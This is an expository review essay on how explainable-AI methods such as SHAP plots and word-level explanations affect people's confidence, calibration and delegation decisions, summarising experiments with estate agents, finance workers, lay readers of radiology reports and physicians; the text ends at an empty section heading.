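# AI explanations that support human metacognition: what they would need beyond current explainable AI

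## How people monitor their own thinking, and what present explanations offer

Metacognition is a person's monitoring and steering of their own thinking. A student uses it when they stop revising because the chapter feels learned, as does a doctor who orders a second test because the first diagnosis came too easily. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for showing people how an AI system reaches its outputs. The two fields developed largely separately, with psychologists studying metacognition mostly in memory and learning, and computer scientists building explanation methods to make opaque models understandable. Both fields are relevant when someone decides whether to accept an AI system's answer, because the decision depends on how much they trust the answer and their own thinking about the question. An explanation that supported metacognition would help with both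 judgments and with choosing what to do next. Most existing methods were designed to account for what the model did.

### Two levels of thinking

The standard account of metacognition comes from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person does the work itself, such as recalling a name or reading an X-ray. The meta-level holds a model of that work and how well it is going. Metacognitive monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level to the meta-level, and people usually express its result as confidence. Metacognitive control is the flow back down, in which the person acts on the model by continuing, checking, changing method, seeking help or handing the task to someone else.

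Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect measuring instruments and studied the distortions in their introspection. In one experiment they describe, students had to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on a coming test, but then recalled only 49% of the items. In another, people saw pairs of numbers and words once and judged which pairs they would be better able to recognise later. These judgments were very consistent but had almost no predictive value. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same wrong image every time. A steady feeling of knowing something is therefore poor evidence of knowing it, yet people still act on the feeling.

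Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the account from memory to reasoning and problem solving. They compare the process to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. A person picks up signs of how the work is going, uses them to judge how confident to be, and then puts in more effort or stops. The new state of the work then produces new signs. In their example, an engineer designing a bridge decides what to do at each step by judging her own progress. Experience tells her that the job is feasible, so she starts. Her first design feels only half right, so she tries a second, which seems better but still bothers her. She then sees that it exceeds the budget, and she calls a colleague to ask about other materials.

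The best evidence for this link comes from experiments in which people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider for as long as they like. People spend little time reconsidering an answer that feels right, and they rarely change it. They think longer and change their answer more often if the first one feels doubtful. Ackerman summarizes this principle in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* as "monitoring drives control". People also settle for answers they believe in less as time passes. In some experiments they submitted answers in which they had only 20% confidence, although they could have replied "I don't know".

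Researchers disagree about whether the mind has a dedicated system for monitoring its own reasoning. Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, instead describe a patchwork of self-management strategies that people pick up from experience and culture. The disagreement is more about the mechanism than the behaviour, so it does not weaken the case for outside support. Their account may even strengthen that case, since a person who learned one strategy can presumably learn a better one.

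### Cues, and why fluency misleads

People working on a problem can't check their answer against the correct one, so they base their confidence on cues, which are anything they take as a sign of being right or wrong. Cues include the speed at which an answer comes to mind, the familiarity of the material, a sense of conflict between two possible answers, and surprise.

Researchers have studied fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind or is taken in, more than any other cue. In an experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe, participants saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when these appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when they appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds. Because the experimenters set the delay themselves,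 independently of correctness, the result shows that fluency causes the feeling of correctness. Much of the other evidence on fluency is only correlational.

Fluency often works as a cue because easy problems tend to produce quick answers, and people tend to get easy problems right. It misleads people when a problem feels easy for some other reason. People judge the anagram HIWEN easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, although it is harder to solve. Familiar subject matter makes people more confident about logic problems but can make them worse at solving them, because their existing beliefs interfere. Conflict between possible answers is a more dependable cue. Problems that suggest two competing answers are harder than problems that suggest one, and people feel less sure of their answers to them. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar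 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

A language model can write smooth, well-organised prose in support of a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so how easily the text reads is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) argue that such systems demand more metacognition of their users, and point out that people give less further thought to information they process easily. A fluent explanation may therefore remove the doubt that would have prompted a check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) adds that readers find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one, so they may come away with a higher opinion of both the AI and their own grasp of the subject.

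### Two judgments and a decision

Studies of trust in AI easily miss that a user makes two judgments. Self-confidence is the person's estimate that their own answer is or will be right, and confidence in the AI is their estimate that the AI's answer is or will be right. If people accept more of an AI system's advice after reading its explanations, they may trust the system more or trust themselves less, and a count of accepted answers cannot show which. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an experimental study with estate agents and finance professionals, asked for the two estimates separately, partly for this reason.

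If accuracy is all that matters and checking is impossible, users should choose whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the system's. A user with a 70% chance of being right should accept the answer of a system with an 80% chance, but should keep their own answer on a case where their chance is 95%. Where checking is possible, low chances for both are a reason to look for a third source. These decisions require estimates for the case at hand, and the system's overall accuracy is only a starting point for them.

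It is unclear whether people compare their own chance of being right with the AI's. *Knowing (Not) to Know* proposes that they mostly consult their own confidence and hand the task over when their ability feels insufficient, whatever they think of the AI. If so, an explanation that changed only their opinion of the AI would miss the judgment that matters most. Some findings fit this proposal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first and then saw the AI's prediction. Each additional point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a prediction that contradicted their own. But people who did compare the two probabilities would also yield less often when sure of their own answer, so the result doesn't show which account is right. Whichever is right, misplaced self-confidence can do harm. *Beyond the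 Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI advice that they should have taken.

### Calibration and resolution

People's confidence in their answers can be accurate in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely their average confidence matches their average accuracy, and resolution is how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

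Two people might each answer ten questions and get six right. The first reports 60% confidence on every answer. Her calibration is perfect because her average confidence equals her average accuracy, but she has no resolution because her reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second reports 90% confidence on each right answer and 50% on each wrong one. His average confidence is (6 × 90 + 4 × 50) / 10 = 74%, which makes him overconfident by 14 points, but his resolution is perfect because his reports separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

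*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls resolution "metacognitive sensitivity" and describes a common way to measure it. The measure, called the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 1 for the second person. It is 0.5 for the first, the level expected by chance, because all her reports tie.

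Suppose both people can hand over any question on which they are less than 80% confident to an AI system that is right 80% of the time, even on questions they find hard. The first person hands over all ten and can expect eight right answers. The second keeps the six he is sure of, all of which he gets right, and hands over the other four, of which the AI should get 3.2 right, for a total of 9.2. He does better despite being overconfident, because he is less confident on the questions he would get wrong and hands over only those. If he had reported 95% confidence on his right answers and 85% on his wrong ones, his resolution would be as good as before, but his overconfidence would keep him from handing over any questions, and he would get only six right.

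Calibration therefore mostly affects how much people delegate, while resolution affects which cases they delegate. Nelson and Narens cite earlier work that treats resolution as more fundamental. Resolution also seems harder to improve. Ackerman and Thompson report that training university students to solve difficult syllogisms, the two-premise arguments of formal logic, reduced their overconfidence but did not help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Anything that makes an overconfident group less confident in general will improve its calibration, so researchers who test an AI explanation by measuring only average confidence could mistake a general drop in confidence for a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

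### How much a convincing explanation is worth

An explanation is itself a cue. The reader finds it convincing or does not, and adjusts their confidence in the AI. Whether the adjustment is justified depends on the cue's diagnostic value, which is how much more often the cue appears with right answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact relation:

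P(right | convincing) = P(convincing | right) × P(right) / P(convincing)

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and its explanations convince the reader in 90% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. The reader then finds 88 explanations convincing, 72 for right answers and 16 for wrong ones. P(right | convincing), the probability that an answer is right given that its explanation convinced the reader, is therefore 72/88, or about 82%. Without the explanation it was 80%, so the reader learns very little about whether an answer is right from finding its explanation convincing.

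Suppose instead that the explanations still convince people in 90% of the cases where the answer is right, but in only 30% of the cases where it is wrong. That gives 72 convincing explanations of right answers and 6 of wrong ones, so the probability that a convincingly explained answer is right rises to 72/78, or about 92%. The whole gain comes from explanations being less convincing when the answer is wrong. Making all explanations more convincing would move the probability back towards that of the first case.

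The unconvincing explanations differ even more. Answers with unconvincing explanations are still right 67% of the time in the first case (8 of 12), but only 36% of the time in the second (8 of 22). Suppose a user working alone would get 60% of these questions right, with the same accuracy on any subset of them. With the first kind of explanation, this user does best by accepting every answer, however convincing its explanation, which gives 80 right out of 100. Answering the 12 questions with unconvincing explanations alone would lower the total to about 79. With the second kind, accepting the 78 convincing answers and working out the other 22 alone gives about 85, which is better than either the user or the AI would do alone.

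### The main kinds of explanation

Researchers now use a few families of explanation methods, each of which began from a different question. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveys most of them.

Feature attribution shows which inputs drove a model's prediction by assigning each input a share of it. One widely used method, LIME, runs the model on slight variations of a case and fits a simpler model to the outputs. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the inputs as the players. For images, a saliency map colours the pixels that contributed most.

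A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher.

Explanation by similar examples shows which known cases resemble the current one. Some methods display prototypes, which are typical members of a class. A related method estimates how much each item in the training data influenced the decision.

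A written self-explanation is a justification that a language model produces in ordinary prose alongside its answer. It is meant to address the question people ask each other, "What are your reasons?"

Most of these methods explain one output at a time. Others, called global methods, describe a model's behaviour across many cases, for instance by plotting how its price estimate changes with apartment size.

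### Why this output, and whether it is right

None of those questions is about whether the output is right. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, whether the system's judgment is correct, from explanation accuracy, whether the explanation reflects how the system reached that judgment. Other researchers call the second property faithfulness. A system can have either without the other. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant mainly because of a short credit history, and a feature attribution reports this. The explanation is faithful, but whether the applicant would have repaid the loan remains just as uncertain. The report's "knowledge limits" principle, that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident, is closer to the user's question. Phillips and colleagues found little research on how to evaluate this as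 of 2021.

How a model reached an answer can be evidence about whether the answer is right. A sensible user will doubt a model that identified a wolf by the snow in the background. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, accept that explanations can help in this way but doubt that this happens often. An explanation that matches the user's intuitions tends to confirm what the user already thought, and when it conflicts with them, the user often finds it easier to explain the conflict away. They argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI system highlights a path to the exit of a maze, and the user can check the path in a few seconds by tracing it, without knowing anything about the system. A list of the features that influenced a prediction doesn't let the user check the prediction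 in this way.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier user studies. They judged that in 24 of them the explanation gave people no way to check the answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not outperform whichever did better alone, the AI or people. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five tasks where the explanation did allow checking, people working with the AI outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but five tasks are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published. Their claim also covers only decisions about individual cases, and an engineer debugging a model still has good reason to ask why it produced an output.

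More recent experiments suggest that explanations may do little to help users judge whether they are right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when explanations were added to the AI's predictions, but accuracy did not rise. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no effect of explanations on average confidence, so the direction of the effect is not settled. Its figures also give a rough measure of resolution, here how much more confident participants were when the AI's advice was correct than when it was incorrect. On a seven-point scale, the gap was only 0.16 points without an explanation, 0.22 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 0.04 with an explanation of its uncertainty. Explanations tied to something the user can inspect look more promising. In a question-answering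 task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes how an answer to "why this output?" might support metacognition without verifying anything. People who see how a model weighs the evidence compare it with their own approach, usually without intending to. Agreement feels fluent and raises their self-confidence, while disagreement surprises them, which is a cue that their own approach may be flawed. The explanation therefore affects their judgment of whether they are right, but not of whether the AI is right. This improves their judgment only if the model has learned something true about the task. If it has picked up a coincidence in its training data, the same surprise will lead a competent person to abandon a sound opinion.

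## Plots of an AI's overall logic shown to estate agents and finance workers

When people must decide whether to delegate a case to an AI system before seeing its answer, they have to rely on how likely they think they are to get the case right, and perhaps on how likely they think the AI is to do so. Delegation is therefore a useful test of metacognition, because researchers can compare each decision with how well the person and the AI would each have done.

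People are bad at deciding what to delegate to an AI without help. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had online workers choose the right label for each of 100 photographs from ten options. An image classifier labelled 77.0% of them correctly, and people working alone averaged 71.7%. People who could hand any photograph to the classifier averaged 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone. In a simulation of the reverse arrangement, the classifier passed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence score fell below the average human accuracy, and 87.0% of the labels were correct. People and the classifier made different mistakes, but people couldn't use this to choose which photographs to delegate.

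To find the reason, a follow-up experiment asked participants to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Some were also told to delegate unless they were fully certain, and for others the software applied this rule automatically. Delegation rose from 13% to about 34%, so people were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% when the researchers explained the rule and to 77.5% when they enforced it, about what the classifier achieved alone. Certainty was somewhat informative, since people who kept a photograph were right 87% of the time when fully certain and 43% when least certain. But on the 41 hardest photographs, average certainty was not clearly related to how many people got the label right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people consistently acted on how certain they felt, but that this feeling was a poor guide on difficult cases.

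*Knowing (Not) to Know*, by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), tested whether an explanation could improve that feeling. It is the most direct test so far of whether explainable AI changes metacognition. In two experiments, professionals saw plots of how a model generally makes its predictions, then divided a set of cases between themselves and the model.

### What a SHAP plot shows

The plots come from SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for an apartment and the average prediction for all apartments, and divides it among the model's input features. Each feature's share is called its Shapley value.

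Suppose a model predicts prices from size and city alone, and its average prediction is €300,000. Its average for large apartments is €400,000, and its average for apartments in Munich is €450,000. For one large apartment in Munich it predicts €650,000, which leaves €350,000 to divide between the two features. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first. Starting with size adds €100,000, and the city then adds €250,000. Starting with the city adds €150,000, and size then adds €200,000. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

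Size: (€100,000 + €200,000) / 2 = €150,000

City: (€250,000 + €150,000) / 2 = €200,000

The two values add up to the full €350,000. Size and city together add €100,000 more than the sum of what each adds when it comes first, and the rule splits this extra equally between them. The estate agents' experiment used eight features, which can come in 40,320 orders, so practical software relies on shortcuts.

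A SHAP dependence plot shows one feature's Shapley values across many cases. In a plot for size, each dot is an apartment. Its horizontal position is the apartment's size, and its vertical position is the number of euros the size added to the predicted price. The apartment in Munich would sit at €150,000. An equally large apartment in a cheaper city might sit directly below it at €80,000. The general slope of the dots shows how size affects the predicted price, and their vertical spread at any given size shows how much that effect depends on the other features.

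In the plots the estate agents saw, more living space steadily raised the predicted price. The plot for year of construction was U-shaped, because very old and very new buildings raised the predicted price and buildings from the 1960s lowered it. An agent who believed that newer apartments always cost more would have disagreed with this plot. The plots did not show how accurate the model was.

### Three stages and one blind decision

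For the first experiment, von Zahn and colleagues recruited 149 German estate agents through companies in the industry. Each agent predicted the listing prices of four apartments from eight characteristics. A prediction counted as accurate if it came within 10% of the real listing price, and the ten agents with the most accurate predictions received €50 each. The AI used the same eight characteristics and was trained on more than 8,000 other listings.

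In the first stage, all agents saw three example apartments with the AI's predictions but without the real prices. A randomly chosen group also saw the dependence plots, a guide to reading them, and the Shapley values for the three examples. Every agent then estimated what percentage of their own predictions would be accurate, and what percentage of the AI's.

In the second stage, the agents decided for each apartment whether to predict the price themselves or leave it to the AI. They did not see the AI's prediction and could not change their decision. In the third stage, they predicted all four prices, including those they had delegated, so delegating saved them no time. This also let the researchers measure each agent's own accuracy on every apartment. The agents learned the results only at the end.

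The agents saw the characteristics of three of the apartments before deciding whether to delegate, and those of the other only afterwards. This blind decision helps to separate two ways the plots could have reduced errors. If agents learned from the plots to price apartments better, their predictions should improve on every apartment they kept, including those they kept blind. If the plots only helped them recognise which apartments they would misprice, the improvement should appear only where they had seen the characteristics before choosing.

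### Lower confidence and smaller errors

Estate agents who did not see the plots expected 54.2% of their predictions to be accurate, but only 10.8% were, an average overestimate of 43.3 percentage points. Agents who saw the plots expected 43.7% and achieved 14.4%, so they still overestimated their accuracy by 29.3 points. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant, so the better calibration came mainly from lower confidence.

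With the plots, delegation rose from 41% to 54% of cases. The average joint error, which combines the agents' errors on the apartments they kept with the AI's errors on the rest, fell from €335,426 to €183,929. Delegating more cases would have caused part of this fall even if the agents had been no better at choosing which ones, because the AI's errors were much smaller than theirs. If agents without plots had delegated 54% of cases and the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the joint error would have been about €290,000. The rest of the fall came from smaller errors within each group. The average error fell from €477,712 to €289,856 on kept apartments and from €130,366 to €91,992 on delegated ones, although the second change was only marginally significant. Choosing better which apartments to delegate would produce this pattern, but averages in euros give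 expensive apartments a lot of weight, and these figures come from fewer than 450 decisions.

The AI alone had an average error of €113,524, so the agents would have done better to delegate every apartment. On average, those who saw the plots expected the AI to be accurate 68.7% of the time, 25 percentage points more than they expected of themselves, yet they kept 46% of the apartments instead of delegating them. If they had simply compared these two expectations, they would have delegated far more. This fits the proposal that people rely mostly on their own confidence when deciding whether to delegate, though the agents may also have expected to beat the AI on particular apartments or preferred to stay in control.

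von Zahn and colleagues argue that the agents had not simply learned to price apartments better. On apartments that agents kept after seeing the characteristics, the plots reduced the average error by about €174,000. On those they kept blind, the estimated effect was close to zero. The plots also left unchanged the weight that agents gave to each characteristic in their own predictions. The case against learning is reasonable but less firm than the near-zero estimate suggests. Each agent made only one blind decision, which left fewer than 80 blind predictions to analyse, and the difference between the two effects was significant only at the 10% level.

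### Loans that people judge well and badly

In the first experiment, agents gave one estimate of their accuracy across the whole task, so the researchers could measure calibration but not resolution. For the second, the researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers and analysed data from the 152 who passed attention checks. The task was to predict whether borrowers had repaid loans from other private individuals, given six facts such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Participants made 30 delegation decisions, five of them blind, and stated for each loan how confident they were in themselves and in the AI.

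The main results were similar. The gap between expected and actual accuracy fell from 11.8 to 4.2 points. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct final predictions rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The evidence that lower confidence had narrowed the gap was weaker this time, because the drop in participants' overall estimate of their own accuracy was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.067).

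To study resolution, the researchers sorted the loans by how well an earlier group had judged them without any AI. They counted a loan as one that people judge well if at least 70% of that group had predicted its outcome correctly. The plots lowered confidence on both kinds of loan, but more on the loans that people judge badly.

| | Confidence without plots | Confidence with plots | Accuracy of the earlier group |
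|---|---|---|---|
| Loans people judge well | 69.8% | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| Loans people judge badly | 67.5% | 61.0% | 46.2% |
| Difference in points | 2.3 | 5.2 | 34.3 |

The difference in confidence between the two kinds of loan more than doubled, so the plots did more than lower confidence overall. But the difference was still small compared with the 34-point difference in accuracy. With the plots, people remained 61% confident on loans where their expected accuracy was slightly below 50%. The measure is also only indirect evidence of whether people could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, because it shows whether they were less confident about loans that others find hard.

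The plots made confidence less accurate on the loans that people judge well. People were already too cautious about these loans, and their confidence fell further, from 69.8% to 66.2%, when about 80% would have been justified. The working-paper version of *Knowing (Not) to Know* acknowledges this as a potential drawback of correcting overconfidence. The harm seems to have been small in this experiment, since delegation rose significantly only for the loans that people judge badly.

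The loss could be larger for skilled people, who have more correct answers to lose by deferring. Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself*, studied 51 people who received advice from an AI, and measured their metacognitive efficiency, which is roughly their resolution relative to their skill at the task. Stronger performers needed higher metacognitive efficiency to benefit from the AI. The study was small and exploratory and tested advice instead of delegation, but the result makes sense, because a strong performer gains only by deferring on the right cases, while a weak one can gain by deferring to a better system almost indiscriminately.

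### Disagreement as a cue

Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that a plot of a model's logic can make people doubt themselves because they are surprised to find that they disagree with the model. In their example, a loan officer learns that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She begins to doubt her judgment of new clients in particular and hands those applications over to the AI. This would explain how a general plot could change people's confidence more on some cases than on others.

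The second experiment offers some evidence for this account, because disagreement with the AI appeared to lower confidence while agreement did little to raise it. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how similar the AI's way of making predictions was to their own. Among those who saw the plots, confidence fell substantially only in the group that reported less similarity, and it fell more on the loans that people judge badly. In the group that reported high similarity, confidence hardly changed, apart from a marginal rise on the loans that people judge well.

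This comparison is much weaker than the one between people who did and did not see the plots, because nobody assigned participants to agree or disagree with the AI. They rated the similarity after seeing the plots, and people who doubt their own method may be more likely to say that the AI works differently. If so, the low-similarity group would show lower confidence even if the plots had affected everyone equally. That group also included people who answered 5 out of 7, which is mild agreement that the AI's approach resembled their own. The researchers acknowledge that asking about similarity both before and after the plots would have been more precise, but they feared that asking twice would influence the answers.

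The plots may have given agents a cue besides disagreement with the model. In the first experiment, delegation rose most for apartments in Munich (37 points) and Berlin (31 points). The plots showed that being in Munich changed the predicted price by widely varying amounts. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that agents may have concluded that apartments there are especially hard to price. Agents could conclude this without disagreeing with the model.

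In another experiment with estate agents, *Please take over* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found that agents who knew the field well generally delegated more when they received explanations. Less knowledgeable agents did so only when the explanations matched what they already believed about apartments and prices. If disagreement were the main reason for delegating, the less knowledgeable agents should have shown the opposite pattern. The two experiments' findings are compatible if agreement can also increase delegation, such as by making the AI seem trustworthy. Explanations of single predictions also seem to change how people approach a task mainly when they confirm existing beliefs, so the effect of disagreement may depend on the kind of explanation.

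### What the plots left unchanged

The plots had no significant effect on people's estimates of the AI's overall accuracy in either experiment. In the second experiment, people's confidence in the AI on individual loans fell by about two points, both for loans that people judge well and for loans they judge badly. The plots therefore made people more realistic about themselves but did not change where they expected the AI to succeed or fail.

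The plots also did not help the estate agents predict the AI's prices, and did not change their beliefs about how it weighed each characteristic. Von Zahn and colleagues see this as a reason to think that the benefit did not come from a better understanding of the AI. It is also a problem for their explanation, because people can notice a mismatch with the AI's logic only if they have learned some of it. The tests may have been too coarse to detect what the agents learned, or the agents may have gained a general impression that pricing was more complicated than they had thought.

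In the first experiment, agents who saw the plots rated their trust in the AI 0.93 points higher on a seven-point scale. Using mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the steps that might have produced it, the researchers estimated that higher trust accounted for about 31% of the increase in delegation and better calibration for about 23%. Calibration also accounted for about 38% of the reduction in errors on apartments the agents kept, but trust did not account for this reduction. However, the trust questions seem to have come in the closing questionnaire, after the agents had seen how well the AI had done, which makes the estimate for trust hard to interpret.

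All these estimates are weaker evidence than the differences between the randomised groups. Random assignment shows that the plots changed both confidence and delegation. It does not show that the first change caused the second, because the plots may have changed other things along with confidence. The estimates are also unstable. The 38% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 133%. In the second experiment, confidence on individual loans accounted for about 104% of the increase in delegation, compared with the 23% for calibration in the first. Confidence probably contributed, but the experiments do not establish how much.

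### Could any unsettling information have done the same?

Both experiments began with overconfident people, so anything that lowered their confidence was likely to improve their calibration. The comparison groups saw no plots, so it is unclear whether the content of the plots mattered or whether any eight unfamiliar charts would have lowered people's confidence. A comparison group could have seen plots from a model trained on scrambled prices, or a warning that most agents get few prices right. If either had lowered confidence as much, the model's logic would have had little to do with the result.

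The findings on individual loans are the best reply to this objection. If the plots had only made people less confident in general, confidence should have fallen about equally on every loan, as it did when participants decided without seeing a loan's details. Once they could see the details, their confidence fell more on the loans that people judge badly. Something in the plots, or in the way people examined each loan after seeing them, made their doubts more selective. A warning might have had a similar effect by making people examine each case more carefully. Von Zahn and colleagues compare their result to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it. If the plots worked by prompting people to spell out their own method, a well-chosen question might do the same without any information about the AI.

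The more serious omission is a test with a faulty model. According to the researchers' theory, people who disagreed with a model that had learned false patterns would doubt themselves without good reason. In the first experiment, the AI was far more accurate than the agents, so doubting themselves usually helped them, and the results can't show how much a worse model would hurt competent people. Contrastive explanations, which directly address the user's own hypothesis, would face the same problem.

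Feedback could also change these results. Participants in both experiments learned how they and the AI had done only after making all their decisions, whereas people who use a system at work often see some of its successes and failures. The effect of such information is hard to predict. When Fügener and colleagues showed people the correct label after every photograph, neither delegation nor accuracy changed significantly. *Enhancing AI Use*, another set of experiments with images, tested showing people how certain the AI was before each decision and whether it had been right afterwards. Either kind of information alone did not improve joint performance and in some cases harmed it, but showing both led people to delegate more often and more effectively. The added benefit of the combination was statistically significant for the second 50 images but not the first 50. The estate agents made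 four decisions in about 12 minutes, which is too short a session to show whether their confidence would have stayed lower after a month of seeing real prices.

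## Explanations of single predictions, and the cost of checking them

Von Zahn and colleagues showed people how a model works in general before they saw its answer to any case. Most explanations instead come with a single prediction that someone has to accept or reject. That person can compare the AI's answer with their own, and if the two differ, the explanation is part of the evidence about which one is wrong. But the explanation can help only if the person examines it, which takes effort.

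### Lay readers of radiology reports

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) studied this kind of decision with 4,302 online workers in the United States. Each worker read one sentence from a radiology report, along with the sentences around it, and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. A control group worked without AI. A second group saw the AI's classification, and a third also saw the words that contributed most to it. For a sentence about a clear ear canal and a normal eardrum, the explanation listed "normal" and "clear" as words the AI associates with a normal diagnosis.

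The AI was a simple text classifier in two versions. One learned from 727 labelled sentences and agreed with medical experts 89% of the time, while the other learned from a fifth of those sentences and agreed 70% of the time. The study's data are from 2019, so its explanations are much simpler than the prose that language models now write.

The researchers took the majority answer of at least three workers for each sentence and condition. They did not ask the AI groups for an answer or a confidence rating before showing the AI's classification, because answering twice might have influenced the final answer. They used the control group's majority answer to estimate people's initial judgment of each sentence, and the control group's average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, to estimate their self-confidence. The study therefore measured which sentences people tend to get wrong or feel unsure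 about, not how well any individual monitored their own thinking.

Across all sentences, the odds of a correct majority answer were about 1.5 times as high with an explanation as without one. The clearest effect was on sentences that the control group had got wrong:

| AI's classification | Correct answers without explanation | Correct answers with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
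| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

Explanations of right answers predictably helped people who would otherwise have been wrong. More interestingly, when the AI made the same mistake that people made without it, explaining the mistake still led more of them to the correct answer. Genc and colleagues suggest that the explanations exposed bad reasoning. Some listed words such as "canal" or "left" as signs of an abnormality. A reader who had reached the same conclusion as the AI could see that its reasons were poor, and might then have questioned their own.

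This result should be treated with caution. The analysis covers 184 cases in which the control group was wrong, and the percentages are consistent with only 20 cases of wrong advice in each group. If so, the rise from 25% to 50% is five more correct majority answers. Guessing between two options would also produce 50%, so the explanations may have made people distrust the AI without showing them the right answer. Alternatively, the listed words may have drawn attention to the relevant part of the sentence, helping people read it better without reconsidering anything.

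Explanations had no significant effect for sentences that the control group had got right. Genc and colleagues do not report this result separately for right and wrong AI advice, so it could hide cases in which explanations of wrong advice led people to give up a correct answer. The effect of explanations was also significant only for sentences on which the control group felt less confident, as one would expect if people look for more information when they doubt themselves. However, the estimates for the different kinds of sentence are too imprecise to establish that the effects differ. The role of the AI's own confidence is even less clear, because the abstract states that explanations helped more when the AI was confident, but in the regression the effect was significant only when the AI was less confident.

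### How physicians handle disagreement with an AI

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, studied what people think when an AI contradicts them by asking physicians to think aloud. In the main experiment, 47 novices, some still medical students, decided whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each diagnosed one patient from a CT scan alone. For two more patients, they also had a table of lung measurements and a one-line recommendation, without reasons, from an AI system. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made one of the two wrong, but told participants that the system was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so participants could have used them to check the advice.

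The novices diagnosed 76.6% of cases correctly without help, 90.5% with correct advice and 54.5% with incorrect advice. Of the 44 who noticed the incorrect advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final diagnosis. At least 12 physicians therefore abandoned a correct diagnosis because of one line of incorrect advice, even though the evidence against that advice was on the same screen.

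Jussupow and colleagues distinguish self-monitoring, in which physicians judge their own reasoning, from system-monitoring, in which they judge the AI's. Physicians can base either kind on general beliefs or on the evidence in the case. One participant did both using only her general beliefs. She had correctly diagnosed COPD, but when she noticed that the AI disagreed, she reflected that she was no expert and that the tool was probably accurate, and she changed her diagnosis without looking at the scan again.

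Other physicians went back to the evidence but examined only one side of the disagreement. Some rechecked the data behind their own diagnosis but not the data behind the AI's. One tried to make sense of the AI's wrong advice and settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that seemed compatible with both views. Another rightly rejected the AI's advice, but for a reason she had made up. She decided that one unusual lung measurement must have misled the system, although the measurement was consistent with the correct diagnosis. Only some participants used all the data to reconsider both their own reasoning and the AI's, which the researchers call active consideration.

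Physicians who explained the AI's advice away were about as confident in their decisions as those who actively considered both sides, with average ratings of 3.34 and 3.30. Those who gave in to the AI because of their general beliefs averaged 1.81. These groups were small, but the ratings suggest that people can resolve their doubts by finding a reason, whether or not it is a good one. Experience may not protect against this. The accuracy of 12 radiologists, who had practiced for about nine years on average, did not differ significantly from that of the novices with either kind of advice, though the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage. The radiologists ignored the AI more often when it disagreed with them, even when it was right.

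The physicians had to guess at the AI's reasons. An explanation would supply those reasons, which should help people weigh both sides, but it would also give more material to people looking to justify keeping their answer. Consistent with that risk, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz found in *Expl(AI)ned* (2023) that such explanations matter mainly when they confirm existing beliefs. Users may also overestimate how well they understand the model, an illusion of explanatory depth that Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied in explainable AI.

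### When checking is worth the effort

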